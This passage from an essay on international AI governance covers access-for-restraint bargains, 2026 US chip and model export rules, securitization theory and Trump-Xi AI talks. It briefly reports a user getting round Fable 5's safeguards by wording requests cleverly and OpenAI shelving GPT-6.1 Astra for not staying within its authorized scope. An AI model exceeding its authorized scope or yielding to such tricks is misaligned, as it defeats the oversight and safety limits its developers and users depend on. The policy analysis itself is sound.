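CERN does no military work and makes its results public, so members give away little by taking part. A laboratory that published the strongest AI models would give everyone access to their dangerous abilities. Belfield concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the military value of AI and the risk of theft. Politics can also end a country's access to a civilian laboratory, as when CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

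Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies, which he compares to the program that built the F-35 fighter. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. In return, they could use the models over the internet, or licensed organizations in their countries could receive copies. The United States would make the final decisions, but its partners could object or leave. Belfield ranks this project above a private or a purely national one for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility.

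A laboratory devoted only to safety research would avoid much of the difficulty. It could publish methods for controlling AI without publishing the strongest models, and each rival would benefit when the others used those methods. But it would give states less reason to accept restraint, because most governments want economic growth and medicine from AI.

| Proposal | What is on offer | For whom | Condition | How the offer could end |
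|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Skills, computing power, joint projects | Member states | Common standards and monitoring | The agency stops its help |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips in large quantities | States that meet the agency's standards | Safety rules and chip tracking | Sellers refuse the next generation or disable chips |
| Allied partnership | Use of the models, perhaps copies | American allies and companies | Money or resources, and strict security | The US cuts off use, but copies may survive |
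| Chips for Peace | Benefits of safe advanced AI | Above all, countries that would otherwise miss out | Members regulate AI at home | Members tighten export controls |
| French fund and "1% AI" scheme | Money and computing infrastructure | Mainly developing countries | No restraint | Donors stop paying |
| CERN for AI safety | Research on controlling AI | Members, and others if it publishes | A contribution to the costs | Members expel a state, which keeps what it has learned |

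### Whether access spreads the danger

India kept its plutonium after Canada ended its help, and a country that has received a copy of an AI model could keep it after breaking an agreement. Chips are less of a problem because they lose their value over time. Providing access over the internet is the safest way to share a powerful model, because the supplier can end that access within hours. But it leaves the recipient completely dependent on the supplier.

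Belfield compares a shared model to low-enriched uranium, which works in a power plant but not in a bomb. Anthropic sold a similarly restricted model, Fable 5, in June 2026. According to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), Fable 5 was a version of the more dangerous Mythos 5 with sensitive requests about hacking, biology and chemistry blocked or redirected, and only vetted users got Mythos 5 itself.

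However, the comparison is too favorable to AI. A state needs an enrichment plant to turn reactor fuel into bomb material, but a user might get past a model's safeguards just by wording a request cleverly. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that probably no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such tricks, and that someone will likely find a trick that unlocks a wide range of abilities. A government that promised the world access to such a model would be taking a real risk, and might later have a good reason to break the promise.

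### Whether recipients can trust the offer

In June 2026, a US order barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable and Mythos, which led Anthropic to disable both. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that American export controls had until then focused on chips and tools rather than on foreigners' access to AI itself. The order did not fit well with the White House's plan of the previous year to export complete packages of American AI to allies, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, called it a reversal.

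The concern was that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem, replied that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Foreign users had done nothing to cause the order. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet British customers lost the model along with everyone else. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, responded by raising technological sovereignty and pointing to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

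Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the government first let Anthropic give Mythos back to "trusted" American organizations. It lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic promised to work with officials on standards for future models. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the government had imposed the controls by private letter, and it was unclear whether export law could be used this way.

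The suspension was short, and it broke no bargain, because no country had limited its own AI in return for access to Claude. But the argument for an exchange depends on states believing that they will lose the benefits if they cheat and keep them if they don't. The June order made it easier to believe that a state that cheats would lose access, but harder to believe that a state that complies would keep it.

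Even a small risk of losing access can make a generous offer worth refusing. Suppose a country can run its own AI program, worth 6 a year, or give it up for access to a foreign model, worth 10 a year. Over ten years, its own program would bring 60 and secure access would bring 100. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance at the start of each year that the supplier cuts the country off for good, leaving it with nothing because it has given up its own program. The expected value of access is then 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰), or about 59, so the country should refuse. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, access is worth about 76 and the country should accept.

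Nuclear suppliers faced the same distrust, and the International Atomic Energy Agency now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for states that follow the rules but lose their normal supply. An AI agency could run a copy of a shared model in a neutral country and end a state's access only after finding that it had broken the agreement. This procedure would be too slow if someone found a way to make the model help with biological weapons. The agency might therefore guarantee only older models, whose dangers people understand better, though these would be worth less.

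### The chip rules of November 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to write such an exchange into US export law with the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and the strongest models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes faced the strictest, and most others faced limits on how much they could buy.

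Few people outside the first group liked the rule. Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, argued that export controls "shouldn’t constrain allies; they should constrain adversaries". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that by May, a week before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration had signaled that it would repeal it. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A country that had changed its policies to qualify would have lost the offer within months.

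The regulation that replaced it, released on November 16, is stricter about China but offers other countries less in return. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, but companies based in the United States are exempt if they report every month, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

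Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate that computing rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's total for AI by the end of 2026. Belfield's chip agreement would need to close the same loophole by restricting remote access, since a state excluded from chip sales could otherwise rent the same chips in another country.

But the rule can also apply to chips that a data center has already bought and installed, if it starts renting them to restricted customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). So a Malaysian company may find that Washington has changed the terms after the sale. The five countries need licenses because chips might reach China, not because their AI is unsafe. Malaysia can't earn an exemption by adopting excellent safety rules, so the restriction gives it no reason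 to adopt them.

### Whether the offer is large enough

The United States has both tightened and loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the newest, to selected Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that controlled sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of such exports, which had previously been presumed refused. One condition in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

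By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Price and the chip's age may have mattered too. Still, Chinese regulators had considered making companies buy domestic chips alongside American ones, a sensible precaution for a government that expects the supply to stop again. Washington had asked for no formal restraint in return, so this did not fully test the exchange claim. But if China won't rely on American chips even to develop AI faster, it is unlikely to slow down in return for them.

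An offer is also worth less when the country receiving it has alternatives. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recalls that American and Soviet interests competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries. A buyer who disliked one side's conditions could try the other. If an American model is worth 100 to a country and a free Chinese one is worth 85, access to the American model is worth only 15 as a reward for restraint. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics of the June suspension said it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. Nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded, which makes China's offer of open models both more dependable and more dangerous than America's.

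The exchange is therefore most likely to work on countries that are behind and expect to stay behind, because they would gain a lot from access and give up little by not building superintelligence. Their restraint would matter more if better algorithms made superintelligence cheap to build, but for now the greatest danger comes from American and Chinese developers. In the two-state game, a larger payoff from joint restraint could end the prisoner's dilemma, but someone has to supply that payoff. Bouverot's €500 million would be about 1 percent of what Alibaba alone planned to invest in its pursuit of superintelligence.

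America's allies might have more success if they reversed the exchange and offered the United States what it needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, in return for American restraint. Belfield suggests that these allies, together with Britain, Canada and others, could threaten to build their own joint project if Washington excluded them from its own. They could use the same leverage to demand independent tests or a slower pace. But he doubts the threat is very credible, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defense.

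## Whether the threat is declared to humanity or to the nation

An offer of chips or medicine means little to a government that believes its survival depends on having the strongest AI. Whether states will accept restraint therefore depends partly on what they think the danger is and whom it threatens. Since the 1990s, international relations scholars have studied how people persuade governments that something is a threat, and to whom, under the name "securitization".

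### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A speaker with some authority, such as a president or a respected scientist, says that something valuable will not survive unless people act at once. The thing in danger is often a state, but it can also be a religion or a way of life. The speaker then asks an audience, such as a parliament or the voters, to accept measures they would normally reject, like secret programs, detention without trial or war. If the audience refuses, the speaker has only attempted to securitize the issue.

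Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, uses an example to show that the number of deaths has little effect on whether people expect a country to respond with force. Suppose a country builds a coal power plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten of its neighbor's citizens every year. Nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the same country fired a missile that killed five people, many would expect the neighbor to bomb the launch site.

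Under this theory, a securitized threat can still be real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that a successful securitization shows that someone described a threat persuasively, not that it really endangers a state. By the same logic, a real danger may never be securitized. As early as 1993, Wæver warned that governments could use securitization to expand their power without good reason.

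In macrosecuritization, a term Buzan and Wæver developed in a 2009 article, the thing to be protected is larger than a state. During the Cold War, for example, leaders on each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life, and many smaller conflicts became part of that struggle. The protected group need not include everyone. Someone who wants to save the free world from China is thinking beyond one country but still has an enemy. Buzan and Wæver thought appeals to defend states and civilizations last longer than appeals to defend humanity, probably because people define themselves against a clear rival, and humanity as a whole has none.

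### Why great powers rarely act for humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, used these ideas to ask why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for human survival. The tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract of his dissertation. He studied three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI (since 2014). He looked more briefly at others, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change.

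Sears counted a case as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority declared a threat to humanity and offered a way to survive it, but states didn't do enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. A case could therefore count as a failure even if states signed a treaty.

He found that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree, because no world government can act for humanity. Their leaders face two competing accounts of the danger. In one, humanity has to survive a common threat, and in the other, the nation has to survive its rivals. When leaders accept the national account, they fear the rival more than the common threat. Three conditions influence which account they accept: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each account's domestic supporters have, and what the leaders themselves believe.

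The coding is open to dispute. Futerman's summary lists nuclear nonproliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole as at least partial successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as threats to humanity has succeeded, and that existing studies do not explain well why. Both views of nuclear weapons are defensible, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably slowed their spread but left thousands of warheads in place. Sears had only about ten cases, so recoding two or three would change the record substantially.

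### The Baruch Plan

Atomic energy shows how the two accounts compete. On June 14, 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to choose between "the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead. Lewis-Jones opens *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* with this speech.

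Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls later. At the end of the year the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan got no further, because Moscow could still veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

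All the parts of a macrosecuritization were present. Baruch had authority, said that humanity was in danger, and proposed measures that would have been extraordinary for any state. But he didn't convince the audience that mattered most. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of research that builds on Sears, describes his own president, Truman, as only half persuaded by the calls for international control, which Stalin seems never to have considered. In the negotiations, states put their economic and political sovereignty ahead of controls they thought desirable, according to Ozga (2001) in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*.

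However, the plan might have failed even if both leaders had been terrified of the bomb. The American sequence required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet sequence required the United States to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Each side had to trust the other during the transition, and shared fear of a weapon doesn't create that trust by itself. A better account of the danger would therefore have helped only if someone had also solved the problem of who would go first.

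The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and then negotiated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite this case to argue that a policy adopted for national reasons can become the first step towards a common rule. But the convention is a doubtful success by Sears's standard, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons program after signing it.

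Futerman is more hopeful about AI than about the bomb because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody would have to give up an advantage they already had, as the United States would have had to in 1946. The lock-in article is more pessimistic about this early stage, because people disagree about how dangerous a technology is while it is new, and by the time they agree, too much depends on it for them to give it up easily. The article quotes an analogy from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. They earn five times as much on each rung, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

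### Aschenbrenner's national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government will end up running a national project to build superintelligence. He writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win", and dismisses proposals to pause as "clearly not the way".

Futerman objects that Aschenbrenner's essay turns a threat to humanity into a contest between nations. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to AI endangering humanity. Aschenbrenner says he was kept awake at night by the thought of China or another adversary stealing an AI that could do the work of AI researchers.

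Word counts show what a writer emphasizes, but not everything he believes. Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously enough to want America to spend part of its lead, perhaps six months, on safety research. The two men disagree more about whether a national victory would make superintelligence safe than about whether it is dangerous.

Futerman also thinks the essay could help bring about the race it predicts. A national project of the size Aschenbrenner describes would be so expensive that a government would pay for it only if it believed survival was at stake. Without that belief, states might find it fairly easy to agree on a pause, since they would mostly be giving up an enormous and dangerous expense. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because companies such as Alibaba have since committed tens of billions of dollars without a national project. But it still applies to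 anything too expensive for companies to fund alone.

Futerman's most practical objection is that once the United States had gained its lead, officials who had just persuaded the country that its survival depended on winning would have to persuade it to slow down. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. He expects similar behavior with AI, and he also expects secrecy to sideline safety researchers, as it did the atomic scientists who wanted international control.

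### The replies to Futerman

Some people who discussed Futerman's criticism online accepted only part of it. One reader agreed that Aschenbrenner had never properly considered treating AI as a threat to humanity, so he couldn't claim that his conclusion was inevitable. But the reader still thought Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about what to do.

Another asked what the alternative was, since national security officials might be the only people able to persuade a Republican administration to take AI seriously if governments would neither pause nor unite against a common threat. Futerman replied that Aschenbrenner's plan was still among the worst options. Governments could continue with technical standards, tests and international reports, which don't require anyone to declare an emergency, and a national race would make these harder too. This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing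 else is possible, but it doesn't show that these measures would be enough, and on Futerman's own view of the danger they may not be.

A sharper criticism was that part of Futerman's case is true by definition. He had written that national framing is "definitionally" dangerous if it leads to "macrosecuritization failure". A reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, and Futerman admitted that he had worded the point badly. Sears's term already includes the failure to deal with the danger, so calling that failure dangerous adds no information. The claim that national framing causes the failure does need evidence.

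That claim is plausible but hard to establish, because rivalry could cause both the framing and the failure. If a shift in power makes two countries afraid of each other, their leaders will probably talk about national survival and also refuse to disarm, and changing their rhetoric may do little. Another of Futerman's readers similarly suggested that military and economic incentives might matter as much as rhetoric, or more. Sears's own conditions include both kinds of cause. An essay can't do much about the balance of power, but it may change what leaders believe. The danger of Aschenbrenner's essay therefore depends on whether leaders' beliefs matter more than the balance of power, and ten cases are too few to tell.

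### The language of risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that governments can avoid some of the danger by talking about risks instead of threats. They examined 25 speeches, reports and articles about AI from American government bodies, technical organizations and news outlets. Writers who speak of threats name an adversary, stress urgency and call for exceptional measures. Those who speak of risks describe conditions that might lead to harm and call for precautions, such as safety margins and monitoring. A writer can use either language to argue for protecting a nation or humanity.

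| | Language of threat | Language of risk |
|---|---|---|
| To protect the nation | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | President Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 |
| To protect humanity | Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, 2023 | Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2024 |

The two government texts differ greatly. The researchers counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. Of the passages they marked by theme, 10.7 percent in the report concerned military themes, compared with 1.6 percent in Biden's order. Regulation accounted for 3.3 percent in the report and 20.3 percent in the order. These differences are partly to be expected, since Congress set up the commission to advise on national security. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the institutions' tasks and consider the evidence for a difference between the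 Trump and Biden administrations inconclusive.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. The researchers put the Center for AI Safety's sentence under "threat" because it mentions extinction and compares AI to nuclear war. Another reader could have put it under "risk", since it contains the phrase "the risk of extinction" and mentions no enemy or exceptional measure.

They recommend making AI part of ordinary policy as far as possible. Biden's order, for example, required developers of large models to report on their training and test results, much as makers of aircraft and drugs report to regulators. They believe this approach is easier to keep up over many years and more compatible with cooperation between countries, but admit that it may lead people to accept permanent insecurity as normal. Their study describes how Americans talk about AI but doesn't measure whether one way of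 talking leads to more cooperation, so the recommendation is based on theory and a few historical examples. Both researchers work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, and they thank Futerman for his comments.

The recommendation also has a limit, because the researchers think a government or an international agency would probably need securitization before it could register and control all AI above a certain capability. Advocates of incident reports and tests can rely on the language of risk, but Miotti's ban on superintelligence would probably need something stronger.

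The researchers' most useful correction to Futerman is that measures a state takes to protect itself can also protect others. If Washington made American companies guard their models better against Chinese theft, terrorists would also find the models harder to get. If it limited what models reveal about biology, it would protect people everywhere. The researchers conclude that the effect depends less on whom a government says it is protecting than on which danger it describes and how it responds. A government may help its rival by accident if it fears engineered diseases, but probably not if it fears the rival's progress.

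### Trump and Xi in 2026

American and Chinese leaders talked about both kinds of danger in the second half of 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits after a three-day summit in Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

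In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the government had established the dialogue and was setting up a direct channel for warnings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him at length but mentions no meeting under the dialogue.

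Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi asked to keep AI under human control. The Chinese summary also promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted.

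The next day Bessent claimed a more specific result, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act by itself in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

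| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Each side can quickly warn the other | A mechanism for communication about AI incidents | Yes, since September |
| Dialogue | Will cover risks and ways to test models | Will cover risks and benefits | Yes, since September |
| Human control | Humans take part in all military decisions | AI always remains under human control | The general aim, but not the military promise |
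| Common rules | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Greater cooperation on AI | Only in general terms |
| Advanced chips | Tighter controls from November | Opposition and a threat of countermeasures | Nothing agreed |

The two accounts are compatible, but they don't describe the same agreement. Xi's phrase about human control could cover a superintelligence that escapes its developers as well as a weapon, while Bessent's promise covers only military use. That promise seems to go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But without an agreed text, nobody can tell what counts as a military decision or what a human has to do to be involved in one.

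Both countries have reasons to keep that involvement small. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The Pentagon had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. An officer who has ten seconds to approve an attack has little control over the decision, despite being involved in it.

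The talks also did not reduce the competition. In September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China because the United States was ahead. After Shenzhen he repeated that whoever wins in AI wins. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that China's summary did not mention the American chip controls, announced three days before the meeting, and that the White House had not yet released its own summary.

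Bessent told CNBC that the AI race with China had nothing to do with the promise of human control over military AI. "We must stay ahead," he said of the race. He called Chinese models dangerous and thought the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He therefore described China both as a source of danger and as a partner in reducing the risks of military AI. Because his defense against Chinese models depended on faster American progress, it left no room for a slowdown, whatever the two countries agreed about military AI.

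These events fit Sears's theory fairly well. The most forceful American measures of 2026, such as the chip controls that Trump's government tightened in November, were meant to protect the nation, and no great power took extraordinary action for humanity. An incident channel doesn't count against the theory. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 without either giving up the nuclear weapons it had aimed at the other. A step that reduced one country's lead, such as a slowdown that both countries could verify, would be better evidence against Sears.

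But the agreements are evidence against the stronger claim that national rivalry rules out useful coordination. Washington and Beijing could agree to warn each other of accidents because each would suffer from a misunderstanding, even if neither cared about humanity. This supports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. It also suggests that people who want incident reporting don't first have to persuade governments to see themselves as responsible for protecting humanity, though people who want to stop the race probably do have to persuade them of something similar.

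Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that Xi will attend. The United States had cut back the summit's agenda by July, and sources that month described the event as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). Trump and Xi will also have to discuss trade, since their truce on tariffs ends on January 10, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they put the promise on military AI into writing in Miami, other governments could at least see what the two countries have agreed to.

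## Whose interests and whose authority the argument serves

President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Many critics who share none of his politics also suspect that the warnings serve someone's interests, usually those of American companies. Others object that the argument takes decisions away from the public, makes advanced AI look inevitable, or rests on poor science. These complaints need separate answers, because whether a warning is true doesn't depend on the motives of the people giving it.

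### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies do something new by talking about a possible future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small, and claiming that only they can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions. He points out that even the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of disaster, and that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 kept to it.

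His main political example is Ursula von der Leyen. In September 2023, she quoted the sentence on extinction to the European Parliament and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, cite the same speech as a sign that stories of catastrophe already influence policy.

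The speech shows how quickly the sentence reached the top of European politics, but it is weaker evidence that the sentence softened the law. Three months after the speech, negotiators agreed on a version of the act with extra duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, mainly companies like OpenAI. The EU's later delays came when governments were talking less about catastrophe and more about competitiveness.

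Critics also see commercial motives. Serazio's (2026) *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* argues that extinction warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is. Promises of cures can do the same, so a company that wants to look powerful has a reason to exaggerate both the danger and the benefit. The Los Angeles Times notes that Anthropic and OpenAI raised the alarm shortly before the American midterm elections and their own expected stock market listings. The analyst Harrison Rolfes thinks a reputation for safety could also give large companies an advantage over smaller rivals, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI và thúc đẩy kiểm soát* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh.

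Safety rules could have a similar effect. Suppose tests and audits cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of that on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend half. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did by requiring reports only above a certain amount of computing power.

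The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Academics also benefit when their subject seems important, but they don't have company shares to sell. Alexander adds that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the claim that they invented the danger to raise money, but they may still find it useful now.

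AI companies' conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence on whether their warnings about risk are more than advertising. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A company that wanted only to advertise could have kept selling. But calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising, and after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had lawsuits and bad publicity to fear.

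Support for outside evaluators is more convincing, because outsiders may find things a company would prefer to hide. But Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's center for AI standards, told reporters that the companies are not asking for more government oversight and want to write the audit criteria and choose the evaluators themselves. Amodei's November proposals contradict the claim about oversight, since he asked Congress for compulsory audits. The claim about criteria and evaluators describes the present arrangement fairly well, since the METR researchers inside Anthropic are there at Anthropic's invitation.

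A 2024 California bill is a better test, because it would have bound the companies. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, which would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. It covered only very expensive models, so it posed little threat to small rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, Anthropic gave it only qualified support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' response counts against the theory that they spread fear of extinction to obtain such laws. But it supports a milder complaint, that a company may warn about catastrophe in general and still resist a law that would make it liable for one.

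Opportunism therefore seems a better explanation than a plot. Kayser-Bril himself thinks the executives probably didn't agree on the strategy in secret, but noticed that the story worked and kept using it.

### How far to trust an interested speaker

A statement can be true even if the speaker benefits from being believed. Fire is a real danger, for example, even though firms that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of it. But the speaker's interest does affect how much we learn from the statement, because a warning that someone would give whether or not it was true is not evidence that it is true.

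Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and then somebody warns you that it is. How much you should change your mind depends on how likely that person would be to give the warning if the model were dangerous, compared with if it weren't.

| Speaker | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it is not | Your estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
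| An expert with nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| A company that gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| A company that loses from warning | 40% | 4% | 53% |

When a company profits from making a claim, its testimony adds little evidence that the claim is true, but it gives a reader who thought the claim 10 percent likely no reason to lower that estimate. Critics who conclude that the claim is false because the company profits from it go too far. They should set the testimony aside and look at the other evidence.

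The same discount applies to people who offer reassurance. Jensen Huang says that there have been too many warnings and that companies can choose their own pace, but his company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Trust matters less when outsiders can check the evidence. They can read METR's account of the July attack, but they have to take OpenAI's word for what GPT-6.1 Astra did in internal tests. So people who distrust the companies have an especially strong reason to want evaluators who can publish what they find.

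### Who gets to decide

Even a sincere warning about AI can give power to the wrong people. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to an "illusion of neutrality". A policy to prevent human extinction looks like a technical matter for experts because nearly everyone opposes extinction, but it also determines who may build AI, who pays for the precautions and whose other problems have to wait. Voters disagree about all of these.

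Some proposals for coordination, such as Miotti's single consortium and Belfield's chip agreement among five countries, do have this defect. In the peer-reviewed literature that Bareis and his co-authors examined, computer scientists and engineers write most of the warnings, and social scientists rarely appear.

But without international rules, a few executives and two governments decide for everybody, so there is no neutral starting point. A treaty at least requires governments to agree, and in many countries parliament has to ratify it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 letter made strong public support a condition for lifting its proposed ban. The complaint therefore applies mainly to how states design an agreement: who has a vote, who can appeal, and whether countries exposed to the risk can see the evidence. It is a weak objection to a duty to report accidents, which takes hardly any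 decisions away from anyone.

A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writing in the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), asks why states that agree on a threat to everyone's survival go straight back to competing, and suggests that they also compete to define the threat. The United States emphasizes existential risk from "frontier models", which makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can use its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. In this account, governments choose a style of regulation first and then look for the risk that requires it. The scholar concludes that states should stop seeking a single framework and test different models of governance in practice.

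This theory explains some things well, such as why each summit's declaration reflected the aims of its host. But its description of the United States was out of date within a year, since the US president now calls the risk to humanity a hoax. The theory also applies to the essay itself, which appeared in the state newspaper China Daily and whose plea for many models of governance suits China's position. States can also compete over how to describe a real danger, as they have argued for decades about who caused climate change while the planet warmed. Separate national experiments also work badly against the danger that worries Bengio, because one failed experiment could harm everyone.

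### Whether the argument makes advanced AI look inevitable

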